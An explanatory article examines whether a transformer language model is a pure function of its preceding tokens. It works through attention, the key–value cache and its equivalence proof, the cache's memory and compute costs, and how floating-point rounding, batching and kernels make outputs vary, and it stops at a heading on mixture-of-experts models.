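# Is a language model only a function of the preceding tokens? The KV cache, internal computation and reinforcement learning

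## What does it mean to call a language model a function of the preceding tokens?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for everything that might come next. Nearly all the large ones in use, including those behind chatbots and coding assistants, are transformers, a neural network design dating from 2017. People who explain these systems often describe a language model as a fixed function of the preceding tokens. This description is meant to correct the natural impression that the program has a running train of thought or remembers its conversations. Critics answer that the program does hold something of the kind while it generates text, in a store called the key–value cache. How far the two sides disagree depends on what each word in the description covers.

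### The formula

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A separate program called the tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. In a chat, the model receives everything as tokens. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2025) points out that for the core model there is no special difference between the user's text and the assistant's, and that the marker tokens showing whose turn it is sit in the same stream as the words. So the "preceding tokens" include the operator's instructions, any documents a search tool has returned, and the part of the answer that the model has already produced. Together these make up the context, which has to fit in a limited space called the context window.

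With tokens x₁ to xₜ in the window, the claim reads:

p(next token | x₁, …, xₜ) = f_θ(x₁, …, xₜ)

The left side is the next-token distribution, which gives a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, given the tokens so far. On the right, f is the network's whole computation, and running it once from input tokens to distribution is called a forward pass. The symbol θ stands for the weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that are set during training and stay fixed while the model runs.

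θ is a subscript because the weights are part of the function and not one of its inputs. Different weights make a different function, with a different distribution for the same text. Whatever the model has picked up in training, from grammar to facts to habits of tone, is in θ. The claim therefore leaves plenty of room for things other than the tokens to matter. It holds only that, for a given model, the tokens are the one thing that varies. Training by reward changes θ as well, and the equation keeps its form.

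### From tokens to a distribution

The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers stored in its weights. This vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth, it is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, followed by a step that processes each position separately. Any vector the network computes along the way is called an activation.

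At each position, the model multiplies the residual stream by weight matrices to compute three vectors, called the query, key and value. It then compares each position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, but not later ones. It takes a weighted average of the values at those positions, giving more weight to values whose keys match the query more closely, and adds the result to the residual stream at the query's position. Real models run many of these operations, called heads, in parallel in each layer.

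*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a small example of attention. The context is "refund order please", and the query at "please" is (1, 0). The keys are (0.5, 0) for "refund", (1.0, 0) for "order" and (0.2, 0) for "please". Multiplying the query with each key gives scores of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.2. The model divides these scores by √2, because the vectors have two entries, and passes them through the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. The shares are about 0.31, 0.44 and 0.25. The attention output is the average of the three value vectors, weighted by these shares, so the vector at "please" now contains information from "refund" and "order" too.

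A model with no attention cannot do this. Elhage and colleagues consider a "zero-layer" transformer, which predicts the next token directly from the current token's starting vector. It receives no information from earlier positions, so at best it can approximate bigram statistics, which describe how often each token follows the current one. It can learn that "Obama" often comes after "Barack", but it cannot use anything before "Barack".

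After the last layer, the model takes the vector at the final position and scores it against a learned vector for each entry in the vocabulary. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, the vocabulary has only four entries, each an action that a customer-support program can take. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking for clarification 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. These probabilities form the next-token distribution, which is the output of f_θ.

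### The random draw

A separate piece of code, the decoder, picks the token. A greedy decoder always takes the most probable one. A sampling decoder lays the probabilities end to end from 0 to 1, generates a pseudo-random number in that range, and takes the token whose segment contains it. In the support example, a draw of 0.5 would select looking up the order, and a draw of 0.7 would select escalating the case. Users can also set a "temperature", and the program divides the scores by it before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the leading option rises from 0.637 to 0.869, and at 2 it falls to 0.453.

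This is why a chatbot can answer the same question in two ways without embarrassing the claim. The function returned the same distribution both times and the draws differed. Hydari and Iqbal add that even the draw is reproducible: fix the state of the random number generator along with the weights, the context, the decoder's settings and the numerical environment, and the same tokens come out again. (The numerical environment is the hard one to hold fixed on shared hardware, where rounding can vary with the other requests in the batch.)

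A random draw affects later computation only through the token it selects. If the number 0.7 led to an escalation, the next forward pass processes the token for escalation exactly as it would if a person had typed it.

### Writing "Fido is a dog"

To produce more than one token, the program appends each chosen token to the context and runs the model again. *information flow in transformers*, by the blogger nostalgebraist, uses the example "Fido is a dog" and treats each word as a single token. Suppose the context starts as only "Fido" and the decoder happens to pick the next word of the sentence each time.

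The simplest way to run the loop is to start over at every step. The model processes "Fido" and the decoder picks "is". The model then processes "Fido is" from the beginning, running both positions through all the layers, and the decoder picks "a". For the last word, the model processes all of "Fido is a", although it has already computed everything at "Fido" twice and everything at "is" once.

A key–value (KV) cache stores the keys and values of the positions already processed, so when "is" arrives, only "is" goes through the layers. At each layer, the model computes a query, key and value for "is", fetches that layer's stored key and value for "Fido", computes attention over both tokens, and adds the new key and value to the cache.

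| Forward pass | Context | Positions computed, no cache | Positions computed, with cache | In the cache afterwards | Token drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fido | Fido | Fido | Fido | is |
| 2 | Fido is | Fido, is | is | Fido, is | a |
| 3 | Fido is a | Fido, is, a | a | Fido, is, a | dog |

That makes six positions without the cache and three with it. The gap grows quickly. For a thousand forward passes starting from a single token, the totals are 500,500 and 1,000.

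The cache holds a key and a value for "Fido" at every layer, usually several of each because there are multiple attention heads. It does not hold the old distributions, or the old queries, since only the newest position's query is needed. It also has no entry yet for "dog", which the decoder has picked but the model has not processed.

When the context starts as a long prompt, the model can process all its positions at once, layer by layer, and fill the cache. Engineers call this stage prefill. The next stage, decoding, proceeds one token at a time. According to Ronacher, a machine that runs its own model keeps the conversation in ordinary memory as tokens, while the graphics processor holds a "working state", mainly the cache, derived from those tokens.

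### The claim and the usual reply

Defenders of the claim mean the start-over version of the loop. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls language models "memory-less functions" and writes f(p) → a, where p is the prompt and a is the answer. The weights do not change between calls, and no variable holds the history. A chatbot can follow up on an earlier answer because the software around the model adds that answer to the new prompt without showing the user.

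People arguing on forums apply the same idea to each individual token. One participant wrote that "there is nothing 'outside' the context window". On this account, the model generates each new token as if it were processing the whole text for the first time. The cache reduces computation without changing the output, because it stores results that would be identical if recalculated.

Another forum participant gives the usual reply: "The internal state in LLMs is the attention keys and values". When a model is about to produce "dog", it uses the vectors it computed at "Fido" and "is", not just the words themselves. nostalgebraist likewise writes that the model "isn't a pure function", the programming term for a function whose result depends only on its arguments.

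Despite this apparent contradiction, the participants agree about the model's outputs. The one who located the state in the keys and values also granted that the tokens fully determine them, and that recomputing everything would give the same results apart from numerical issues. Likewise, nostalgebraist holds that running the model word by word and running it over the whole sequence are the same computation.

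Part of the quarrel comes from using one letter for two functions. nostalgebraist's f takes a single word and its position, such as "a" at position 2 (counting from zero). Nothing in that pair points to "dog", so this f has to get "Fido" from somewhere, and it gets it from the stored keys and values. The f_θ of the claim takes all three words and needs no store. If g is the one-word function, it can be written as

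g_θ(xₜ, cache) → (next-token distribution, longer cache)

Running g over the tokens in order, starting with an empty cache, gives the same final distribution as f_θ. A single step of g takes the cache as an input, while the whole run takes only tokens. Both are fair descriptions of the same program, so to this extent the dispute is about wording.

A system is stateless if nothing carries over from one call to the next unless it is supplied again as input, but "call" has two meanings here. Van Duijn and colleagues use it to mean a whole request, from prompt to complete answer. In the forum arguments, it can mean the forward pass behind a single token. A chat service may be stateless between requests and still hold a cache that grows throughout each answer.

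### Three separate questions

Some of the disagreement survives these clarifications, because people on both sides run together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether the preceding tokens determine the model's output when the weights are held fixed. This concerns only the model's inputs and outputs. A counterexample would be two runs of the same model on the same tokens that gave different next-token distributions.

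Another question is whether a model carries anything besides tokens forward during generation. A recurrent network, the older design that transformers largely displaced, does. It processes one token at a time, updating a hidden vector that it carries from each step to the next. If that vector always starts with the same value, the tokens determine the network's output as strictly as they determine a transformer's. Showing that the tokens determine a model's output therefore does not show that the model carries only tokens forward.

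The formula doesn't settle whether the computation amounts to more than next-token statistics, because very different kinds of function satisfy it. The zero-layer model, which can only approximate bigram frequencies, satisfies it. So does GPT-3, with 96 layers, and so would a program that read the record of a chess game, searched for the best reply and put all its probability on that move.

"Next-token statistics" is also an ambiguous phrase. It can mean counts of how often each token follows a given context in some body of text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of twenty tokens, so most long contexts have never occurred before and a table of counts has no entry for them. The phrase can also mean the true conditional probability of each continuation given everything that precedes it. A good predictor should match these probabilities, but the phrase doesn't specify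 the computation that would produce them.

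## Is the key–value cache only a way to save work?

For the output, the key–value cache is only a way to save work. In exact arithmetic, a model that discards its cache and recomputes everything at every token gives the same next-token distributions as a model that keeps it, because the causal mask prevents each position from attending to later ones.

### Why the stored vectors stay correct

Suppose a model has processed the tokens x₁ to xₙ, and the decoder then picks xₙ₊₁. Let h(i, ℓ) be the residual stream at position i after layer ℓ, with h(i, 0) as the starting vector. The model computes keys and values from these vectors, so the old keys and values are still right if the new token leaves h(i, ℓ) unchanged at every old position and every layer. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics…*, proves by induction over the layers that it does. The starting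 vectors at the old positions don't change, and if the vectors entering a layer at those positions don't change, neither do the vectors leaving it.

Before the first layer, h(i, 0) depends only on the token at position i and, in some models, on i itself, so adding a token to the end of the sequence does not change it.

Now take layer ℓ, and assume that the vectors entering it at positions 1 to n are the same with and without the new token. Each position's query, key and value come from that position's vector alone, through fixed weights, so they are the same too. The attention output at position i is

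a(i, 1)·v(1) + a(i, 2)·v(2) + … + a(i, i)·v(i)

where v(j) is the value at position j. The share a(i, j) comes from the softmax:

a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / [exp(s(i, 1)) + … + exp(s(i, i))]

where s(i, j) is the scaled score of query i against key j. Both sums stop at i. The new token sits at position n + 1, later than any old position, so it appears in neither of them. (In practice, the program usually sets its score to −∞, and exp(−∞) is zero.) The rest of the layer handles each position separately. So h(i, ℓ) is also unchanged, and the same argument applies to the next layer, all the way to the top.

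The proof also has to cover the new position. At each layer, attention at this position uses its own query, key and value and the keys and values of the old positions, but not their queries or residual streams. The model can therefore run only xₙ₊₁ through the layers, using the stored keys and values, and compute the same final vector as a full run over all n + 1 tokens.

### Three tokens, worked through

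In this example, one attention head uses vectors with two entries. Its weights make each query and key equal to the incoming residual vector, and each value equal to that vector with its entries swapped.

| Position | Residual vector | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

A model working from scratch fills in the whole table and computes attention at all three positions. Position 1 can attend only to itself, so its output is its own value, (0, 1). At position 2, the query (0, 2) scores 0 against the first key and 4 against its own. Dividing by √2 and applying softmax gives shares of 0.056 and 0.944, and an output of (1.888, 0.056). At position 3, the query (1, 1) scores 1, 2 and 2. The shares are 0.198, 0.401 and 0.401, and the output is

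0.198·(0, 1) + 0.401·(2, 0) + 0.401·(1, 1) = (1.203, 0.599)

A model with a cache already has the keys and values in the first two rows. It computes the third row and the third query, computes the same three scores, and gets the same result, (1.203, 0.599). It has computed three vectors instead of nine and three scores instead of six.

Without the mask, this would fail at the next layer. Position 2 would also attend to the third token, with a score of 2. Its shares would become 0.045, 0.768 and 0.187, and its output would change from (1.888, 0.056) to (1.723, 0.232). The next layer computes position 2's key and value from a residual vector that includes this output. The key and value stored there for position 2 before the third token arrived would therefore be wrong, and the model would have to recompute every position each time the text grew.

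### Tests on real models

In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with 135 million to 4 billion weights. Each model answered "Explain why the sky is blue in simple terms" twice under greedy decoding, once with its cache and once recomputing all the earlier tokens at every step. Each model produced the same 30 tokens both ways. Recomputing took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long. The largest model, Google's Gemma 3-4B, needed 3.14 seconds instead of 0.82.

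Matching tokens are fairly weak evidence by themselves, because greedy decoding reveals only the top choice, which would often stay the same despite a small error in the distribution. In a stricter check from the same paper, the researchers rebuilt the keys and values and compared them with the stored ones number by number. The difference was exactly zero in every layer with full attention, although in 16-bit arithmetic an exact match depends on doing the additions in the same order.

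In another experiment, whose result is less surprising than it sounds, they gave a small model a "donor" question, "What is the capital of Australia?", and a "recipient" question about the language spoken in France. Partway through the recipient's forward pass, they replaced its residual stream with the donor's and let the remaining layers run. The model answered "Canberra". The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting distribution and the donor's, which is zero only when the two are identical, was zero when they made the replacement at any of the model's 30 layers, and at any of the 24 layers of a second model.

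The architecture guarantees this result if the swap covers every position. From the swap onwards, the remaining layers apply the same weights to the donor's vectors, so they carry out the donor's computation. A transformer with random weights would also score zero. Qasim and colleagues acknowledge that the result is exact because the same weights process the continuation. The experiment confirms that the software has no hidden channel, but it can't show what these models have learned. Replacing the vector at a single position would be more informative, because the later layers would then combine material from both questions.

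### What it takes to rebuild the cache

Qasim and colleagues also make the stronger claim that one stored residual vector per token is enough to recompute every layer's keys and values. For Gemma 3-4B, this would reduce storage from 136 kilobytes per token to 5.

But by their own equations, a layer's keys and values come from the vector that enters that layer, and a model with 34 layers has 34 such vectors for each token. To get from one vector to the next, the model has to run the layer in between, including its attention over all the earlier positions. If the one stored vector is the starting vector, rebuilding the cache amounts to recomputing it from the tokens, because the starting vector is an entry in a lookup table. A token number of a few bytes identifies that entry as well as the 5-kilobyte vector does.

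In *AnchorKV*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat storing one vector per token as requiring a replay of every layer but the last. When they skipped the replay and used a stored vector directly at other layers, they got errors in all 34 runs where the test applied. With the replay, the keys and values were identical to the last bit. A single upward pass can produce every layer's keys and values. In a 24-layer model, this takes 23 layer runs, whereas rebuilding each layer separately from the bottom takes 0 + 1 + … + 23 = 276.

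One can avoid the replay by storing a residual vector for every layer, but this often takes more room than the cache itself. In many recent models, several query heads share one set of keys and values, an arrangement called grouped-query attention. This makes the keys and values small compared with the residual stream. Li and colleagues give these sizes per token:

| Model | Keys and values | One residual vector per layer |
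|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 112 KB | 56 KB |
| Gemma-3-4B | 136 KB | 170 KB |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128 KB | 256 KB |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 256 KB | 640 KB |

*ReKV* (2026) gives the same factor of two for Llama-3.1-8B, and a factor of 3.5 for Qwen2.5-7B. For most of these models, residual vectors save memory only if the model repeats some of its layers. Qasim and colleagues also report that recomputing keys and values can be up to five times faster than reading them from memory. That timing starts from the vectors that enter the layer, so it doesn't include the replay.

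The researchers state one exception to their claim. In 29 of Gemma 3-4B's 34 layers, each position attends only to a window of recent positions. The model marks word order by rotating each key through an angle that depends on its position. In these layers, the residual vector alone did not give the right rotation, so the researchers recovered the values exactly but not the keys. When they ran Gemma with their cache-free method, its score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of sentence completion, fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about the score expected from guessing.

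Li and colleagues fixed this by storing the position number next to the vector, which takes four bytes per token, and by using each layer's own rotation setting. The keys were then exact. The exception limits what a residual vector can restore on its own, but it doesn't make the output depend on anything besides the tokens, because counting the tokens gives the position. Gemma was one of the six models that wrote the same 30 tokens with and without a cache, when it processed the whole text in the normal way.

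### The price of going without

The slowdown of two to four times was measured with small models and very short texts, and it would be greater for longer texts. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Speedup* that the attention work for each new token grows in proportion to the text's length with a cache, but with the square of the length without one, because every position must attend again to all the positions before it.

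Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, works out the costs for Llama-3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. It has 80 layers, each with 8 key–value heads, and each key or value has 128 entries of 2 bytes. The cache therefore needs

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token

where the first 2 stands for one key and one value. At 128,000 tokens, this comes to 41.9 gigabytes, on top of 140 gigabytes for the weights. The tokens themselves, at four bytes each, would fit in about half a megabyte.

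The saving in arithmetic is larger still. For a model with P weights, L layers, q query heads and d entries per head, Singh puts one cached step on a text of s tokens at

2P + 4Lqds operations

Llama-3-70B has 64 query heads, so at 128,000 tokens the formula gives about 4.8 × 10¹¹ operations for a cached step. Processing the whole text from the beginning takes 3.94 × 10¹⁶, roughly 83,000 times as many. The difference in time is smaller, because a cached step spends most of its time reading weights and cache entries from memory. For one Nvidia B200 chip, Singh calculates 22.7 milliseconds for the cached step and 25 seconds for the full pass, based on the chip's specifications rather than measurements. At those rates, a 1,000-token answer would take about 23 seconds with the cache and seven hours without it.

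Keeping the cache also requires moving a lot of data. A chip that serves many conversations at once can read the weights once per step for all of them, but it must read a separate cache for each. With 32 conversations on Llama-3-70B, the chip reads more cache data than weight data when each conversation is longer than about 13,400 tokens.

### The cache as a state

Pakniyat objects to treating the cache as an implementation detail. In systems theory, a state is a summary of past inputs that, together with the next input, is enough to fix what the system does next. The cache fits this definition exactly. If Xₙ is the cache after n tokens and w is the next token, then

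Xₙ₊₁ = φ(Xₙ, w)

z = η(Xₙ, w)

Here φ appends the new keys and values, and η returns the scores that softmax turns into a next-token distribution. Together they play the same role as the one-word function g in the "Fido is a dog" example. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) formulates decoding in much the same way, with the cache as the memory state. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) classifies transformers as recurrent networks whose state has no size limit.

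Qasim and colleagues, on the other hand, call the cache "a speed optimisation and nothing more". The two papers don't disagree about any equation, but they make different claims. One is about information. The tokens and weights fix every number in the cache, so someone who already has them learns nothing new by inspecting it. The other is about the input to the next step. When the model is about to produce "dog", "Fido" can affect the result only through the stored keys and values. Similarly, anyone with the full list of deposits and withdrawals can calculate a bank balance, but the bank checks the balance when a card payment comes in.

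Editing the cache can change a model's output without changing the prompt. Belitsky and colleagues (2025), cited by Xing and colleagues, made small models reason at greater length by adding vectors to the stored keys and values after the prefill stage. Recomputing the cache from the tokens would have erased the change. In normal use nobody edits the cache, and the tokens determine the output. But the experiment confirms that a running model uses the stored vectors and does not process the earlier tokens again.

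The list of tokens is also a state in this sense, because appending w updates it and f_θ computes the distribution from it. Pakniyat uses it this way when describing generation as a whole. The list is tens of thousands of times smaller than Llama-3-70B's cache, but the model has to process all of it to get the distribution, while with the cache it passes only one new token through the layers.

Pakniyat calls the cache a "minimal sufficient statistic". The proof establishes that the cache is sufficient, but not that it is minimal. A minimal state would hold only information that can affect later outputs. If an attention head had output weights of zero, its keys and values would still vary with the text and fill part of the cache, but they would never affect the outputs.

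The cache also does not hold everything the model has computed. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Hidden States Drift* that no later layer turns the last layer's output into keys and values. This is part of a wider limit on what later tokens can read.

### States that can't hold the whole text

If a recurrent network always starts from the same state, a program could discard its current state and rebuild it by running the tokens through the network again. Recurrent networks and transformers are alike in this respect.

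A full-attention cache and a fixed-size state differ in how much they can keep. The *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) gives the size of a full-attention cache as 2nhd numbers, where n is the number of tokens, h the number of heads and d the size of each head's vectors. A fixed-size alternative holds 2d² numbers at any length. With d = 128, that is 32,768 numbers, or 524,288 bits at 16 bits each. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry up to 15.6 bits. Beyond about 33,600 tokens, there are more possible texts than possible states, so some different texts must leave the network in the same state, and it would treat them identically from then on. This limit assumes that the state stores text as efficiently as possible. Real networks can lose details much sooner, because the learned gates that control the updates may fade or overwrite old contents.

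The form of storage also differs. According to Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, an entry in a key–value cache belongs to one token position, while an entry in a recurrent state mixes contributions from many. In the three-token example, many other sets of values would average to (1.203, 0.599), so the output alone isn't enough to determine which ones went into it. The cache still has all three values, and a fourth token could weight them differently.

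Liu and colleagues tested whether this matters in speculative decoding, where a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and a large model checks the guesses. They gave the draft model either the large model's residual vectors, which are mixtures of this kind, or its cache. On Qwen3-8B, the cache improved the guesses furthest ahead, but the overall gain in speed was marginal, partly because a shallow draft model is poor at forming the right queries.

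Dropping old entries can also limit the size of a transformer's cache. Oren and colleagues found that, with a good rule for what to drop, a model could nearly match its full performance on long-text tasks, in some cases with an eighth of the cache. Qasim and colleagues tested the same rule and four others on 512-token contexts. Even with three quarters of the entries kept, the models reproduced only 6% to 28% of the tokens they wrote with a full cache. The two results are compatible, because a model can do a task about as well in different words, and one changed token tends to change those after it. If the rule for dropping entries is fixed, the tokens still determine the output, but the function is no longer the full model's f_θ.

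Some large recent models alternate recurrent layers with attention layers, so they keep both a fixed-size state and a growing cache. Fu and colleagues name Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Nemotron 3 Super as examples. When old text drops out of the context window, the software running such a model can reset the recurrent state or carry it forward. If it carries the state forward, a fact that a user mentioned earlier can still influence the answer after the text containing it has left the window. The complete history of tokens then still determines the output, but the tokens in the window alone no longer do.

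## When does a running model depend on more than its tokens?

The same model can give two different answers to the same prompt, even with random sampling switched off. Every such difference has a cause, and counting that cause as an input makes the system a function again. The cause may be as trivial as the order in which a chip adds numbers, or it may be a paragraph that has dropped out of the context window but still affects the answer.

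### The state of the random number generator

A sampling decoder gets its random numbers from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that computes a random-looking sequence from a starting number called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal note that the draw is reproducible if we count the generator's current state as an input.

The random number generator's state changes with every draw. If two programs start from the same seed but one has drawn an extra number, their states differ and they may choose different tokens from then on.

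Fixing the seed also doesn't prevent the model's probabilities from changing. In the customer-support example, looking up the order occupies the segment from 0 to 0.637. If a small numerical error moved the upper boundary to 0.636, a draw of 0.6365 would select escalating the case instead. To study such errors separately, most researchers use greedy decoding, which users request by setting the temperature to zero. Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, so any change in the text must come from a change in the probabilities.

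### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 7 bits for the fraction. Just above 1, the numbers it can represent are 1/128 apart, or about 0.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

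(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 0.0043 + 1 → 1.0078

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 → 1 + 0.0027 → 1

The two small numbers add up to more than half a step, so adding their sum to 1 rounds up. Each is less than half a step on its own, so adding them to 1 one at a time leaves the total at 1. The exact sum is 1.0043. The 32-bit format, FP32, has 23 bits for the fraction and gives the same result in both orders for these numbers, although other sums can still differ in the last digit.

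A forward pass contains a huge number of such sums, in every attention score, weighted average and matrix multiplication. The programs that compute them on a graphics chip, called kernels, often split a long sum into parts and then add the parts. The proof that a cache changes nothing assumes exact arithmetic, but on a real machine the output distribution varies slightly depending on how the kernels group the terms.

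A running model's output depends on the order in which the chip performs its operations, as well as on the tokens. The kernel, the chip and the shape of the data determine that order. For a given order, f_θ is as deterministic on a real machine as it is in theory. Many explanations attribute the variation to parallel processing, on the theory that the chip's cores finish in an unpredictable order, but a typical forward pass contains no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article published by the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got identical bits every time.

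### With and without the cache

With a cache, the model processes one new position at a time instead of the whole text, which changes the shape of the data. Thinking Machines describe a kernel that handles keys and values in blocks of 32. If 80 positions are in the cache and 48 are new, a kernel that treats the two groups separately needs three blocks for the cached positions and two for the new ones. Without a cache, the same 128 positions fill four blocks, so the kernel groups the same terms differently.

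Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, measured how often this changes the text. They gave three models (LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B) 700 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Each model wrote up to 128 tokens per problem, once with a cache and once without, in float16, a 16-bit format with 10 bits for the fraction. The researchers repeated this for greedy decoding and two kinds of sampling, with five seeds each, and used the same random numbers for both runs in a pair. All 31,500 pairs differed somewhere. In a separate test on 600 problems per model, with 32 tokens each, switching to 32-bit arithmetic removed every difference in the tokens.

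Qasim and colleagues had found identical text with and without a cache in all six of their models. Their test was much easier to pass because it used only one question per model and 30 tokens per answer. In Chodavarapu and Xu's 32-token test, between 1.0% and 1.2% of tokens changed in 16-bit arithmetic. If each token had an independent 1.15% chance of changing, a 30-token answer would be unchanged 71% of the time and a 128-token answer 23% of the time. Qasim and colleagues' question about the blue sky may also have given the models few close choices between tokens.

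Precision is a less likely explanation. Qasim and colleagues calculate Gemma's cache size assuming bfloat16, which is coarser than float16. If they ran the token test in that format, they should have seen more changes. The models, chips and kernels also differed, and any of these can affect the order of addition.

By the same arithmetic, nearly a quarter of the long answers should have matched, so the 100% figure is puzzling. Chodavarapu and Xu report that at least half of the pairs already differed at the first generated token, but also that both versions had identical activations after prefill, which should make the first token identical. Even if their count starts one token later, a 1% rate of change would leave almost every pair in agreement at that point. Something besides rounding may have affected the main experiment, such as a difference in how the two programs handled the prompt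 or numbered the positions. The 32-bit test can't rule this out if it used a different setup, as its much lower rate of change in 16-bit arithmetic suggests.

Early differences would also explain why some of the paper's other figures are so large. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the paired distributions was 10.7 to 12.8 in the main experiment, roughly a hundred times the figure in the 32-token test. Once two runs choose different tokens, they continue different texts, so comparing their distributions no longer isolates the effect of the cache.

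Chodavarapu and Xu found higher accuracy with the cache in eight of nine conditions and took this as a sign that the effect has a consistent direction. But accuracy never exceeded 6.6% in any condition, and most answers probably never reached a result. Verma (2026) found in *Inference for Reasoning Models* that a 128-token limit cut off 99.1% of Qwen3-8B's answers to the same kind of problem. The model's accuracy was 4.85% with that limit and 93.18% with a 1,024-token limit.

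### Is the error in the cache or the residual stream?

Chodavarapu and Xu also conclude that the divergence lies in the cache rather than in the residual stream. They took residual vectors from the cached run and inserted them into the uncached run at the first decoding step, first at one layer at a time and then at all layers together. They reasoned that this should bring the two runs closer if the divergence lay in the residual stream. Inserting the vectors at a single layer had a median effect of almost exactly zero, and inserting them at all layers widened the gap by 2.6% to 5.3% on average.

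This result does little to locate the error. An uncached run discards its activations after every token, so an insertion at the first step can affect later steps only through the token that the decoder picks. If that token stays the same, a perfect correction would remove only the first step's share of the gap, which is about 3% if the gap is spread evenly over the experiment's 32 steps.

The choice between cache and residual stream is also a false one, because the model computes every key and value from a residual vector, so a rounding error in that vector carries into the cache. Chodavarapu and Xu acknowledge that they argue by elimination, and they say that swapping the cached keys and values would test their claim directly.

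A cached run keeps each key and value as rounded when the model first computed it, while an uncached run recomputes and rounds them again at every step. Reproducing the cached run bit for bit therefore requires knowing which tokens the model processed together and which it processed one at a time, as well as the tokens themselves.

### Other people's requests

A server usually processes requests from many users in one batch. The model's operations treat each request separately, but the batch size changes the shape of the matrices, and a kernel may group its sums differently depending on that shape. A user's answer can therefore vary with how busy the server is.

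Thinking Machines generated 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" with Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the best version of these kernels took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

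Verma ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B alone and in four kinds of batch. In a batch of eight copies of the prompt, the answer first differed from the solo run at token 58. In batches of 32 and 128 copies, and in a mixed batch of 128, the answer matched the solo run. The difference did not recur when Verma repeated the series five times, so the result shows that batching can change an answer but not how often it does. The eight prompts were identical, so that batch differed from the solo run in size but contained no new information.

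Such changes happen when two tokens are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared 32,640 predictions by a small Qwen model, made first on each text alone and then in batches of 32. The top token changed in 62 of them. In all 62, the two leading scores had been less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of all predictions. Running each text alone a second time changed nothing.

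They then varied the number format. Batching changed 320 top tokens in bfloat16, 45 in float16 and none in 32-bit arithmetic. The errors were eight times larger in bfloat16 than in float16. This is strong evidence that the errors come from rounding, because bfloat16 has three fewer bits for the fraction and each missing bit doubles the rounding error.

The same researchers found that a test can miss the effect of batch size by chance. With texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 slightly altered the scores in about 54% of predictions, while a batch of 32 altered none. With texts of 512 tokens, no batch size they tried had any effect. On Apple's graphics software, the outputs were identical to the last bit in every case they checked. The dependence on batch size therefore comes from particular kernels, and engineers can avoid it.

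A tiny numerical error can still have a large effect on a long answer, because every later token depends on the one that changed. Yuan and colleagues ran models on 12 setups that differed in batch size and in the type and number of chips. On one setup, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so greedy decoding chose a different word. When a DeepSeek reasoning model with 7 billion weights solved competition mathematics problems in bfloat16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups. The length of its answers to the same problem typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. In 32-bit arithmetic, both figures were zero.

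The effect also applies to sampling. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) compared token probabilities in four models and found that they varied most between 0.1 and 0.9, where a shifted boundary is most likely to change which token is drawn. They add that an outsider might be able to use this variation to infer a provider's hardware, batch size or load.

Changing the software has similar effects. Verma switched Qwen3-8B between two standard attention kernels and got different text for 55% of 256 prompts, compared with under 1% when rerunning the same kernel. Verma also tested prefix caching, in which a server keeps the keys and values for a common opening, such as the operator's instructions, and reuses them for later requests. Turning it on changed the text of 34% to 47% of answers, depending on the model, even though the causal mask makes the stored entries valid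 for any continuation. Average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, which was within the variation between sets of questions. Rounding would produce this pattern, although Verma didn't compare the stored numbers.

### Mixture-of-experts models

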